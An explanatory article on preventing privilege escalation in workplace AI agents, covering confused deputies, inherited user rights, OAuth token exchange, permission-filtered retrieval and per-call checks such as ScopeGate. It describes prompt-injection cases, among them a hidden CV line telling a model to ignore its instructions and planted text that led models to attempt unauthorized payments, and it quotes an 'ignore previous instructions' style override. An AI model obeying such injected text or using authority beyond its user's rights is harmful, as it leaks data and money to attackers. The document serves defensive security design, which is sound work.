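# AI assistants that inherit their users' access rights: preventing privilege escalation and protecting agent instructions and knowledge files

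## Access rights, AI agents and privilege escalation

A workplace AI agent, or assistant, is a language model that a company has connected to its documents and software. It answers employees' questions and may also do things for them, such as sending an email or changing a record. To open a document, the agent needs access rights, which can come from the person using it, the person who built it, or an account of its own. That choice determines what employees can reach through the agent and whether the agent can use files that its users may not read, which can include its own instructions. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from work on shared computers, decades before language models.

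### Access rights

Access rights, also called permissions, record which person or program may read, change or use which resource. As an example, a firm has three employees and four files. Ana and Ben work in sales, and Carla runs the personnel department and administers the computer system.

| | Staff handbook | Ben's appraisal | Pay guidelines | Access register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read | – | – | – |
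| Ben | read | read | – | – |
| Carla | read, change | read, change | read, change | read, change |

The pay guidelines limit what managers may offer when someone asks for a raise. The access register is this table, stored as a file.

Each column is an access control list. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose terms are still in use, defines such a list as the principals that have access to an object. A principal is any entity that can hold rights. The tutorial describes a wall around every object, with a guard at a door in the wall. The guard has to know who may come in and who is standing there.

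Authentication establishes who a user is, usually with a password, and authorization determines what that user may do. Ana's password proves that she is Ana, but it doesn't give her access to the pay guidelines. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline where a reservation clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but only the boarding staff may print the full passenger list, even though both have logged in properly. The airline keeps the list from the clerk so that a police request for it goes to someone senior enough to judge it.

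An empty cell in the table means no access. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this default because its mistakes are easier to notice. A faulty rule that grants access tends to lock somebody out, so the fault surfaces quickly, whereas a faulty rule that forbids access lets people in, and nobody may notice. They also recommend checking every access and are wary of reusing earlier results, since rights change. Half a century later, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six government cyber agencies from five countries, describes systems that check an agent's rights only at start-up, which lets an attacker exploit permissions that are out of date.

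Under least privilege, another of the 1975 principles, a program or user should have only the rights that its current job needs. The main purpose is to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Few organisations come close to this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions. It also cites a count of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more rights than they needed.

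Agents make the principle of least privilege harder to follow because their tasks vary from one request to the next. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one code repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but if the user has signed in with a common type of GitHub token, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. A narrower token would be enough for this task but not for the next one, which might be to repair some code. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

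### Privilege escalation

Privilege escalation means obtaining data or performing actions that one's access rights do not allow. *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG AUTHZ 003)*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, describes two types. Horizontal escalation gives a user access to the data of someone with similar rights, as would happen in the firm above if Ana read Ben's appraisal. Vertical escalation gives a user the powers of a more privileged account, as would happen if Ana could edit the access register.

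The register needs particular care because Ana could add herself to every column with one edit. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a person whose name is not on a file's access list may still be able to get at the file, either by changing the list or by changing who is allowed to change it.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) defines privilege escalation more broadly, as any action an agent takes outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. By that definition, an agent escalates if it opens Ben's appraisal when Ben has only asked about parental leave, even though Ben is allowed to read his appraisal. This breaches least privilege and is worth preventing, but it gives nobody anything that the table forbids. Limiting an agent to its user's row of the table can stop escalation in the older, narrower sense, but it does little to prevent unnecessary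 actions within that row.

### The parts of a workplace agent

An agent consists of a model and what the firm builds around it. The model is a program that takes a text and produces a continuation. It can use the contents of the firm's current files only after other software puts them into its input.

An agent's instructions are the text that specifies how it should behave. They include the system prompt, which the builder writes and which precedes every conversation, and sometimes skill files, which are reusable packages of directions and code for particular jobs. Knowledge files are documents that the builder attaches for the agent to use in its answers. A knowledge file is "referenced" if it stays in its original location with its original access rights, and "embedded" if the builder copies it into the agent. Tools are operations that the model can request, such as searching the firm's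 documents or sending an email. Credentials are the logins, or digital tokens used in their place, that let the agent access other systems.

Suppose Carla has built a personnel assistant from these parts, and Ben asks it how many weeks of parental leave he can take. The software that runs the agent adds Ben's question to Carla's instructions and sends both to the model. The model outputs a call to the search tool with the search term "parental leave". The software runs the search and presents a credential to the system that stores the files. That system checks the credential against its access control lists and returns some passages from the staff handbook. The software adds the passages to the earlier text and sends everything to the model, which then writes an answer for Ben.

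Engineers call this pattern retrieval-augmented generation. A search supplies text, and the model writes from it. Agents that act follow a longer loop. Booth and colleagues describe an agent that takes in instructions, uses them to gather more context, processes the results, possibly takes an action and returns a response. The agent may gather context many times before it responds.

The model only writes a request to open the handbook, and other software decides whether to carry it out. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) emphasize this division in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They write that "the model proposes", and that the surrounding system must still establish who is asking and decide whether to allow the action, because language models are unreliable judges of authorization even when they are not malicious.

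An agent does not necessarily have permission to use a tool just because the tool is on its list. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish what an agent can invoke from what it may do, and add that permission for one step does not carry over to the next. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from company records needs one permission to read the records, another to pass them to an outside service for processing, and a third to send the finished report to someone outside the firm. The person who sets such a task usually names only the goal, and the agent chooses the steps as it goes, so nobody can list in advance every permission it will need.

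### Prompt injection

When the model writes Ben's answer, its input holds Carla's instructions, Ben's question and the handbook passages in a single stream of text. Builders can mark where each piece starts, and developers train models to give priority to the instructions, but neither measure gives the model separate channels for instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

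Prompt injection is text in a message or document that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The user may type it, or the agent may retrieve it in a document, which is called indirect prompt injection. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model approves him. In Carla's firm, the equivalent attacker would be anyone who can get text into a document that the search tool returns.

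Older technologies had the same weakness, but engineers fixed it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could act as a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) says a redesign in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Programmers can similarly submit database queries in a form that keeps the user's input separate, so the database never runs that input as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equally complete fix. He advises builders to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, above all with safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

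Carla could write in the system prompt that only Ben may hear about his appraisal, but that instruction would be just more text in the stream, and the model might not follow it. The file system, however, applies the appraisal's access control list to every request, whatever text the model has read.

### Where an agent's rights come from

An access list can protect the appraisal from Ana only if the file system can identify the request as hers. But the file system receives the agent's credential, which can represent any of three parties.

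An agent can represent its user by inheriting that person's access rights, so it can reach only what the user can reach. Microsoft offers this for agents that work for a signed-in employee. The employee's login produces a token that carries both the agent's identity and the employee's permissions. The agent can then open only what the employee is already allowed to open and has consented to let it access.

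An agent can represent its creator, if it uses the creator's stored login for everyone who runs it (Microsoft calls these maker-provided credentials). Or it can represent itself, with rights that an administrator has granted and that stay the same whoever is asking. An agent that watches network logs in the background has no user whose rights it could use, and Microsoft gives such agents their own identity. An agent that needs a mailbox or a calendar can have a user account as well.

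Suppose Ana asks the personnel assistant what Ben's appraisal says. If the assistant inherits Ana's rights, the file system checks her row, finds an empty cell and returns nothing. If it uses Carla's credentials, the file system checks Carla's row and returns the appraisal. If the assistant has rights of its own, the result depends on what the administrator granted. An assistant that may read every appraisal can show Ben's to Ana, while one that may read none cannot show Ben his own.

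Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its access rights gets it to use them on their behalf. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a company-wide coding assistant that runs on the company's credentials, so a developer can ask it to fetch the contents of a repository they cannot access. Another example, from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, is a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

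Inherited rights seem to suit the cases so far, but they are awkward for the pay guidelines. Carla wants the assistant to answer questions about raises in line with the guidelines, without letting Ana and Ben read them. If the agent has only Ana's rights, it cannot open the file when Ana asks. Carla can add Ana to the file's access control list, but then Ana can open the file herself. If the agent runs on Carla's credentials or on its own rights, it can read the guidelines while Ana cannot. The text is then part of the input from which the model writes Ana's answer, and there may be little besides the model's own behaviour to keep it out of that answer. The agent's instructions pose the same problem for every user, because the model has to read them whoever is asking.

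Each source of rights therefore has to be judged by whether it lets people use the agent to reach data they could not open themselves, and by how it affects the secrecy of the files the agent works from.

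## The argument for limiting an assistant to its user's rights

The case for inherited rights goes back to a compiler accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy published the account in 1988 as a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy*, which gave the problem its name. His diagnosis applies to a workplace agent with few changes.

### Hardy's compiler

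A compiler translates the code that programmers write into code that a machine can run. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging information. The compiler ran with the customer's rights, so it could write to any file that the customer could.

Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers made the compiler record this in a statistics file, STAT, in SYSX. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a right of its own called a home files licence, which allowed a program to write to files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.

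One customer learned the name of the billing file and typed it as the destination for the debugging information. When the compiler requested write access to BILL, the operating system opened the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging information.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse files in SYSX, but somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output in it. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until the engineers added the licence, and they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a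 file to see the problem.

In Hardy's view, the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources. The licence was for the statistics and the customer's rights were for the debugging output, but a request to open a file contained only the file's name. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using, and the operating system opened the file if either was enough.

Tymshare then added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. If the compiler had requested BILL under the customer's authority, the request would rightly have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority did not involve files. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

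### The same failure in an agent

Suppose Carla's personnel assistant runs on her stored login. The parts of Hardy's story then correspond to parts of the agent as follows.

| Tymshare | Carla's firm |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The personnel assistant |
| The customer who runs it | Ana |
| The licence to write in SYSX | Carla's credentials |
| STAT, which the compiler needs for its job | The pay guidelines |
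| BILL, which the licence also happens to cover | Ben's appraisal |
| The file name that the customer types | Ana's question about Ben's appraisal |

The customer destroyed a file and Ana would only read one, but both problems have the same cause. Carla lent the assistant her login so it could use the pay guidelines, and that login also gives it access to the appraisals.

Ana doesn't have to break anything or mean any harm. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread that Mark Miller started in 2026, Alan Karp, who works on computer security, says a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". This definition covers innocent requests as well as hostile ones. Karp complains that people keep mistaking the problem for a bug in how the deputy checks its inputs. He also says that least privilege has nothing to do with it, which seems a little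 strong. If Tymshare's licence had covered only STAT, the billing records would have survived. But a customer could still have ruined the statistics by typing the name of STAT, so a narrower licence would have reduced the damage without removing the fault.

An agent is harder to repair than a compiler, because a patient programmer could have found every line of the compiler that opened a file, whereas an agent's requests depend on whatever text is in the model's input. Surapani and colleagues list this among the differences from the older problem, and add that the hostile request may arrive inside an email or a document. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers also generally do not train models to question whether a user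 has the authority to make a request.

So it is unpromising to give an agent two sets of access rights and rely on the model to choose correctly between them. An agent that inherits its user's rights has only that one set, so the model doesn't have to choose.

### The condition for a confused-deputy failure

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the failure as a condition on access rights. They represent a system's permissions as a set *R* of pairs. If the pair (Ana, handbook) is in *R*, Ana may access the handbook. A confused-deputy failure occurs when an agent, working on a task from a properly logged-in user, accesses a target such that

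(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

The problem arises when a user has no right to a resource, but the agent does and carries out the user's request anyway. For example, a user with no right to the personnel database might ask an agent to "show me all employee salaries". The agent has access to the database because it also does administrative work.

The outcome of this request depends on how the agent gets its rights. Here, *U* is everything the user may access, *A* is everything the agent may access in its own name, and *L* is a limit an administrator has set on what the agent may be used for.

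When the agent uses its own rights, the database checks the query against *A* and returns the salaries. Both halves of the condition are true, and only a refusal by the model could have prevented the failure.

With inherited rights, the query arrives with the user's identity attached. The database checks the query against *U*, finds no right to the salaries, and refuses, even if the model wrote exactly the same query as before. The condition can't be met under this design because the agent has exactly that user's rights while working for them.

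The intersection rule allows only what is in both *U* and *L*. The user who asked for the salaries gets the same refusal, because the salaries are not in *U*. The limit matters for users with more rights, as the table shows for an agent whose job is to summarise meetings.

| Who asks for the salaries | Agent's own rights, including the database | Inherited rights | Intersection, with a limit to meeting notes |
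|---|---|---|---|
| A sales employee | Returns them | Refuses | Refuses |
| A payroll officer | Returns them | Returns them | Refuses |

Microsoft uses the intersection rule for any application that acts on behalf of a signed-in user. Its *Develop delegated permissions strategy* gives the example of an application with permission to update every profile in an organisation. An ordinary employee who runs it still can't update a colleague's profile, because the employee couldn't do so without it. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Bob, who has rights to the finance and administration departments' files, can open three of five documents himself. When he uses a summarising agent limited to finance and engineering, he can open only two. Another agent has no departmental limit, but it still can't show Bob the personnel guidelines.

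The limit mostly protects the user. Hardy remarks in passing that Trojan horses also run with their user's full authority and turn those rights against the user. Red Hat has the same objection to agents that take over a user's login, since anyone who compromises the agent gains everything the login allows. If the payroll officer's meeting assistant is limited to meeting notes, it cannot access the salaries even if it goes wrong.

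A narrower limit gives more protection, but an agent that serves a whole company needs a limit wide enough for every job anybody gives it. Red Hat's solution is to deploy the same summarising agent several times, with one limit for personnel and a different one for finance and engineering. If agents pass work to each other, the system keeps only the rights that everyone in the chain shares, so each step can remove access but never add it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) builds a similar rule into an authorization system that checks each action against both the agent's own identity and the authority the user has delegated to it.

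David C repeats a broader version of the rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from any party, including the user, its privileges should drop to that party's. While reading email from a stranger, an agent would have no more access than that stranger.

Every right in the intersection is also in *U*, so an argument that inherited rights are safe against the user also applies to the intersection rule.

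Read literally, Siu and colleagues' condition also makes the recording of statistics by Hardy's compiler a confused-deputy failure, although Tymshare had built the compiler to do it. The customer had no right to write to STAT, but the compiler did, and it wrote there while doing the customer's job. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) offers a similar definition but adds that the deputy must act as a consequence of the user's request. Under that definition, an agent that happens to run a nightly payroll job while Ana is asking about leave would not be a confused deputy, but the compiler still would, because it recorded statistics as a result of a customer running it. Karp's definition does distinguish writing to BILL from writing to STAT, since the customer chose BILL and Tymshare chose STAT.

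A compiler with only the customer's rights could not have overwritten the billing records, but it could not have recorded any statistics either. Hardy anticipated this and reminds readers who try other solutions that STAT, the statistics file, also needs protection. The pay guidelines in Carla's firm are in the same position as STAT.

### The argument in premises

The argument for inherited rights needs four premises:

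1. The systems that hold the data check every access by the agent against the rights of the user.
2. The agent has no second source of authority.
3. Software outside the model makes the check.
4. Only that user sees the output.

It follows that a user can't obtain anything through the agent that the user's own rights would not allow.

Suppose that Ana controls the model completely, perhaps through a deceptive prompt or persistent pressure over a long conversation. The model writes any request she dictates, word for word. She makes it request Ben's appraisal, and the software passes the request to the file system. The file system checks Ana's rights without consulting the model and denies the request. If she tries every other file in the firm, she will get only the ones she could have opened herself.

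The agent can therefore retrieve only what Ana may read. The model can summarise this material, mix it up or invent things about it, but it can't reveal the contents of a file that never entered its input. The same limit applies to actions. If Ana has the model request a change to the access register, the system refuses, just as it would if she made the request herself.

This argument holds regardless of the model's honesty, intelligence or training. The quality of the model affects how useful the agent is to Ana, but it can't widen her access. The agent can still have large practical effects, because it may find in a minute a badly protected file that Ana was always allowed to open but would never have come across.

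Limiting an assistant to its user's rights also simplifies administration. Carla's firm already has rules about who may read what, and Ibrahim and Li point out that an employee's assistant can inherit these rules, so nobody has to write them again. When Ana moves to a different department and Carla changes Ana's row, the assistant's access changes too.

### What goes wrong without each premise

The salary example shows what happens if the database checks the assistant's rights instead of the user's. This mistake is easy to make because the database may have no record of the user. Close argues in *ACLs don't* that access control lists can't give correct decisions once more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass from one to the next. If Ana asks the assistant and the assistant asks the database, the database receives a message from the assistant.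 To check Ana's rights, it needs trustworthy evidence that the request came from her, such as a token derived from her login.

The check also has to cover every access. An assistant that filters its document search by Ana's rights but reads calendars through an unfiltered tool still exposes everyone's calendars to her. If one agent passes a task to another with wider rights, Ana may gain access through the second agent that the first could not give her. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats this as one of the main authorization failures of such systems.

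Inheriting a user's rights does not limit an assistant to those rights if it also has a second source of authority. Hardy's compiler inherited its user's rights, but it failed because it also had a licence to write to SYSX, where the user had no right to write. An agent that logs in as Ana for some tools and as Carla for others has the same problem, and it would be misleading to say that it inherits its user's rights.

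Keeping the two logins separate may not be enough. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare a program's authorities to keys on a ring. A program that knows what each key is for can use the right one, but it can still become a confused deputy if it tries every key until a door opens. An agent does this if its software retries with Carla's login after Ana's is refused. A programmer might well add this retry just to make the agent more reliable.

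An agent can also gain authority through text, without any login. Carla uses her own rights when she writes the instructions or copies a file into the assistant. The model then reads that text every time Ana asks a question, and no later check compares it with Ana's row. The second premise is therefore false to the extent that an agent has instructions or embedded files its users are not allowed to read, and the argument does not protect those texts.

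Suppose the assistant has Carla's login, and the model is instructed to refuse questions about other people's appraisals. Ana can then try to persuade it to reveal someone else's appraisal. She might say that she is Carla, or that Ben has asked her to look.

Measurements suggest that persuasion works often enough to matter. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which planted text contained an instruction to take an unauthorized action, such as paying the attacker, presented as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19%. At least one flagship never attempted it. These attacks came from planted text, and the rates may differ when a user types the request. But even a 19% rate would make the model's refusal a weak safeguard, especially since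 Ana can try as many times as she likes.

Mellafe Zuvic also examined LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. Each lets the developer choose which tools the model may call, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are allowed. In a test with a simulated payment system, the model output a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's standard software carried it out. A separate program that checked the account against a list of verified accounts blocked the same request, as well as all 48 variations designed to get past it.

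The list must come from outside the model. If the model could add accounts to it, text that corrupted the request could corrupt the list too. For the same reason, the user's identity must come from the login, not from the conversation.

Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to resist such attacks is worthwhile, because it reduces the number of bad requests that reach the outside check. They object to relying on training alone, because it makes obedience likely but doesn't guarantee it, and it leaves no record of a decision that an auditor could examine.

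The last premise fails when the answer reaches people other than the one who asked. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* gives the example of a finance chief's agent in a shared channel. The agent is allowed to retrieve executives' pay on the finance chief's authority, but it posts the figures where junior analysts can read them.

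Prompt injection can have a similar effect. If Carla asks the assistant to summarise a document in which Ana has hidden an instruction, the model may use Carla's rights to email Ben's appraisal to Ana. Every access passes the check, because Carla may read the appraisal and send email. The argument shows that an agent is safe against its own user, however thoroughly that user deceives it, but it does not show that the agent is safe against anyone else.

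### Capabilities, Hardy's own remedy

Hardy did not recommend inherited rights. He thought the trouble at Tymshare began with how programs asked for files. To write to a file, the compiler needed the file's name and permission to write to it. The customer supplied the name BILL, the licence supplied the permission, and the operating system combined them.

A capability is a reference that a program can't forge and that both identifies a resource and authorizes whoever holds it to use that resource. Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes Hardy's summary of the idea, "don't separate designation from authority".

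In Hardy's redesign, the compiler has a capability for STAT from the beginning. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. The compiler sends the statistics through the first capability and the debugging information through the second. A customer without a capability for BILL can't give one to the compiler, so the attack can't start. Hardy later worked on KeyKOS, an operating system built on this principle. The systems usually turned out smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, although he had expected capabilities to take up most of the storage.

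When an assistant passes on its user's identity, it in effect asks the file system to open Ben's appraisal for Ana, and the file system looks up what Ana may do. Her rights are what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. While the assistant works for Ana, it can open every file she can, including files that have nothing to do with her question.

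With capabilities, Ana could give the assistant access to only the staff handbook. The assistant could then open nothing else, even if the handbook contained hidden instructions to fetch all her email. This is much closer to least privilege than lending it all her access rights, and it protects Ana as well as protecting others from her. Capabilities also let a program work safely with authority from several people, which is impossible with inherited rights.

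But people often use an assistant because they don't know which file they need. Ana asks about parental leave without knowing that the answer is in the handbook. Something has to turn her question into a set of references, and if the model does this by searching everything she can read, it regains most of the ambient authority. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces capabilities all the way from the user to the tool, and they describe combining capabilities with tasks in ordinary language as unexplored.

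Partial versions exist. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), trusted software converts the user's authorization into a grant that specifies the task's purpose, the permitted operations and where data may go. An agent may give a helper a narrower grant but not a wider one. A monitor outside the model checks each operation that moves data.

Capabilities would not fully solve Carla's problem with the pay guidelines. If she gave the assistant a capability for that one file, Ana couldn't direct it to Ben's appraisal, but the capability wouldn't limit how much of the guidelines the model repeated to Ana. Hardy's compiler kept its two jobs apart because ordinary code sent the statistics to one file and the debugging information to another, and a language model has no such separation.

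## How the user's rights are enforced between the request and the data

To check Ana's rights, the file system needs trustworthy evidence that the personnel assistant's request came from her. The same is true of the index that finds passages for the model, the tools that change records or move money, and any other agent that takes over part of the job.

### Delegated tokens

The crudest way to let an assistant work for Ana is to give it her password, or control of a browser in which she has logged in. The assistant can then do everything she can, in every system that accepts the login, for as long as the login lasts, and nobody can tell from the logs which actions were hers. Some products work through a browser. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined five commercial agents in May and June of that year, reports that ChatGPT's agent mode gives the model control of a remote browser.

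A delegated token is a much narrower loan. Most business software handles these with OAuth, a family of standards that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. The part that matters most for agents is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define as a way to trade one token for another. In Carla's firm it could work like this:

1. Ana signs in with the firm's authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The assistant receives a token that identifies Ana and is valid only at the assistant.
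2. The model requests a file. The assistant's software sends Ana's token back to the authorization server, adds a token that identifies the assistant, and names the file system as the destination.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for Ana there. If so, it issues a new token.
4. The assistant's software presents the new token to the file system, which validates it and then looks up Ana's row.

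The new token has these parts:

| Part | In this example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The file system | Other services should reject the token |
| Subject | Ana | The file system checks her rights |
| Actor | The personnel assistant | The file system can apply extra limits to the assistant |
| Scope | Read | The assistant can't change files |
| Expiry | 60 seconds | A stolen copy soon stops working |

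The 60-second lifetime comes from an example in the standard, and a firm can choose a different one. The standard also allows a token that leaves out the actor, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. With such a token, the file system can't distinguish the assistant from Ana. If the token includes the actor, the file system can apply the intersection rule, for instance by letting Ana change her own address but refusing the same change when the assistant requests it.

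The model plays no part in enforcing the user's rights. If it writes "I am Carla" into a tool call, the token still identifies the user as Ana. The tokens can stay in the surrounding software, so the model never has to read them.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the agent's software to name the server it wants a token for and to send the token with every web request. The server must reject any token not issued for it.

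Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing a token it received to another system. If the firm's document server forwarded Ana's token to the payroll system, payroll would have to accept tokens meant for other services. Anyone who ran a server that Ana used could then use her token to access payroll. The document server must instead get a separate token for payroll, either for Ana or for itself. If it gets one for itself, payroll checks the server's rights instead of Ana's.

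The rules favour starting with a narrow scope. A token might allow only reading, and when the agent tries to write, the server refuses and names the required scope. The agent's software can then request a new token. It should ask for the old scopes along with the new one to keep its earlier permissions, but the token therefore tends to accumulate rights over a long task. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the July 2026 revision mostly clarified how established OAuth practice applies to agents and introduced no fundamentally new ideas.

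Authorization remains optional in the protocol, though, and many servers omit it or implement it with flaws. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which more than 40% exposed tools with no authentication. The surveyors tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. Existing specifications also have no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token, according to the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026).

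### Permission-filtered retrieval

A workplace assistant often searches an index of passages copied from files instead of the files themselves. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way and returns the passages with the closest numbers. The file system's access control lists don't protect these copies, so the index needs its own way to apply Ana's rights.

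Builders commonly enforce users' access rights outside the embeddings, according to *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026). They can attach access rights to each passage and filter by them, keep separate indexes for different groups, or put a gateway in front of the index. Some researchers have tried to build the access rules into the embeddings themselves, for example by rotating the vectors differently for each policy.

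With a filter, the order of the steps matters. Suppose Ana asks how parental leave affects her bonus, and the assistant is set to retrieve ten passages. Of the ten best matches in the whole index, eight come from pay reviews and personnel notes that Ana isn't allowed to read, and two from the staff handbook.

| | Filter after ranking | Filter before ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Passages the search ranks | All of them | Only those Ana may read |
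| Passages the index returns | 10 | 10 |
| Passages the filter then removes | 8 | None |
| Passages that reach the model | 2 | 10 |

Neither order shows Ana anything she may not read, as long as the filter works. But if the index filters after ranking, the model doesn't receive the handbook passages that ranked eleventh or twentieth, and may answer that the firm has no rule on the subject. The software can compensate by fetching more matches. If Ana may read one match in five, it needs to fetch about 50 to end up with ten, and if she may read one in a hundred, about 1,000.

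Filtering afterwards is also riskier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it the easiest method to build and the weakest, because the index has already returned the forbidden passages and only one filter keeps them from the model. Giving the model all ten passages with a note about which ones Ana may read would be weaker still, because only an instruction would keep the model from using the forbidden ones.

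*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, likewise concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. It favours row-level security, in which the database itself adds the access condition to every query, so a programmer can't forget it. In one experiment the survey cites, this reduced leaks between customers sharing a system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, but a difference of about two queries is weak evidence on its own. A stronger argument is that a database rule covers every program that queries the database, whereas a filter in the assistant's code covers only the assistant.

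Filtering first slows the search. Fast indexes find close matches by moving from one passage to its neighbours, which works less well if the filter excludes most of the neighbours. Separate indexes avoid this, but their number can grow quickly because twenty groups of employees can form more than a million combinations, each of which could in principle have its own set of readable files. A passage that several groups may read also needs several copies. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes a compromise that groups passages by who may read them, then copies and merges the groups to stay within a storage limit.

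Access rights stored next to each passage in an index are also a copy, so they can be out of date. If Carla removes Ana from a file's access control list at nine in the morning and the index updates at midnight, the file system blocks Ana from nine onwards, but the assistant can keep quoting the file to her until midnight. The update can be large because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, a policy change affects every passage that the policy covers.

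This is the stale-permission problem that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in 1975. One remedy is to recheck the selected passages against the current access control lists just before they go to the model. For ten passages, that means at most ten lookups. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends such a check because ordinary permission rules can do little to constrain the model's output once the text is in its input. The check has to read permissions from the file system, because a second filter that reads the same outdated copy will make the same mistake.

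Rechecking doesn't help when Carla has just given Ana access to a file. The index still lists the file as forbidden to Ana, so the file never reaches the second check. But this error only keeps the file from Ana for a few hours, and she will probably complain.

### Per-call authorization

When an assistant can act as well as read, its builder has to make two decisions that are easy to confuse: which tools the assistant has, and whether it may use a tool in a particular way for a particular user. A refund tool may be appropriate for an assistant in the sales department, but a refund of €5,000 to an unknown account is not. The only difference is in the values the model fills in, here the amount and the account. Per-call authorization checks those values outside the model each time the assistant calls a tool.

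If the tool sends Ana's token to the payment system, the payment system can do this check itself. But many firms have one key for an outside payment service, which has no record of Ana and can identify only the firm. Software between the model and the tool then has to check the call, because the check can't be done at any later step.

In a June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic examined specific versions of the public source code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, and found no such check by default between the model's output and the tool's execution. LangChain and its companion LangGraph look up the tool by name, check that the values have the right form, and run it. A developer can add a step in which a person approves the call, but there is none by default. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and then passes on the model's values. If the tool doesn't exist, the model gets a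 "not found" message and nobody gets a security alert. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and works with keys of limited scope, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or currency the model wrote.

These are design choices, and the audit doesn't describe them as vulnerabilities in the usual sense. The frameworks leave authorization to the developer who builds on them. A format check can reject a word entered in place of an account number, but it can't detect that a correctly formatted account number belongs to a thief.

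Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program that runs each call through a series of checks:

| Check | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Scope | A tool that the operator's policy does not list |
| Authorization | A value outside the permitted list, such as an unknown payout account |
| Money ceiling | An amount above the limit, or one that is not an ordinary number |
| Idempotency | A payment without a trusted one-time key, which might otherwise go through twice |
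| Default deny | Everything else, including any call that causes an error |

ScopeGate blocked the 48 prepared attacks. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls produced by a model that attacked it over 40 rounds and could read the reasons for each refusal.

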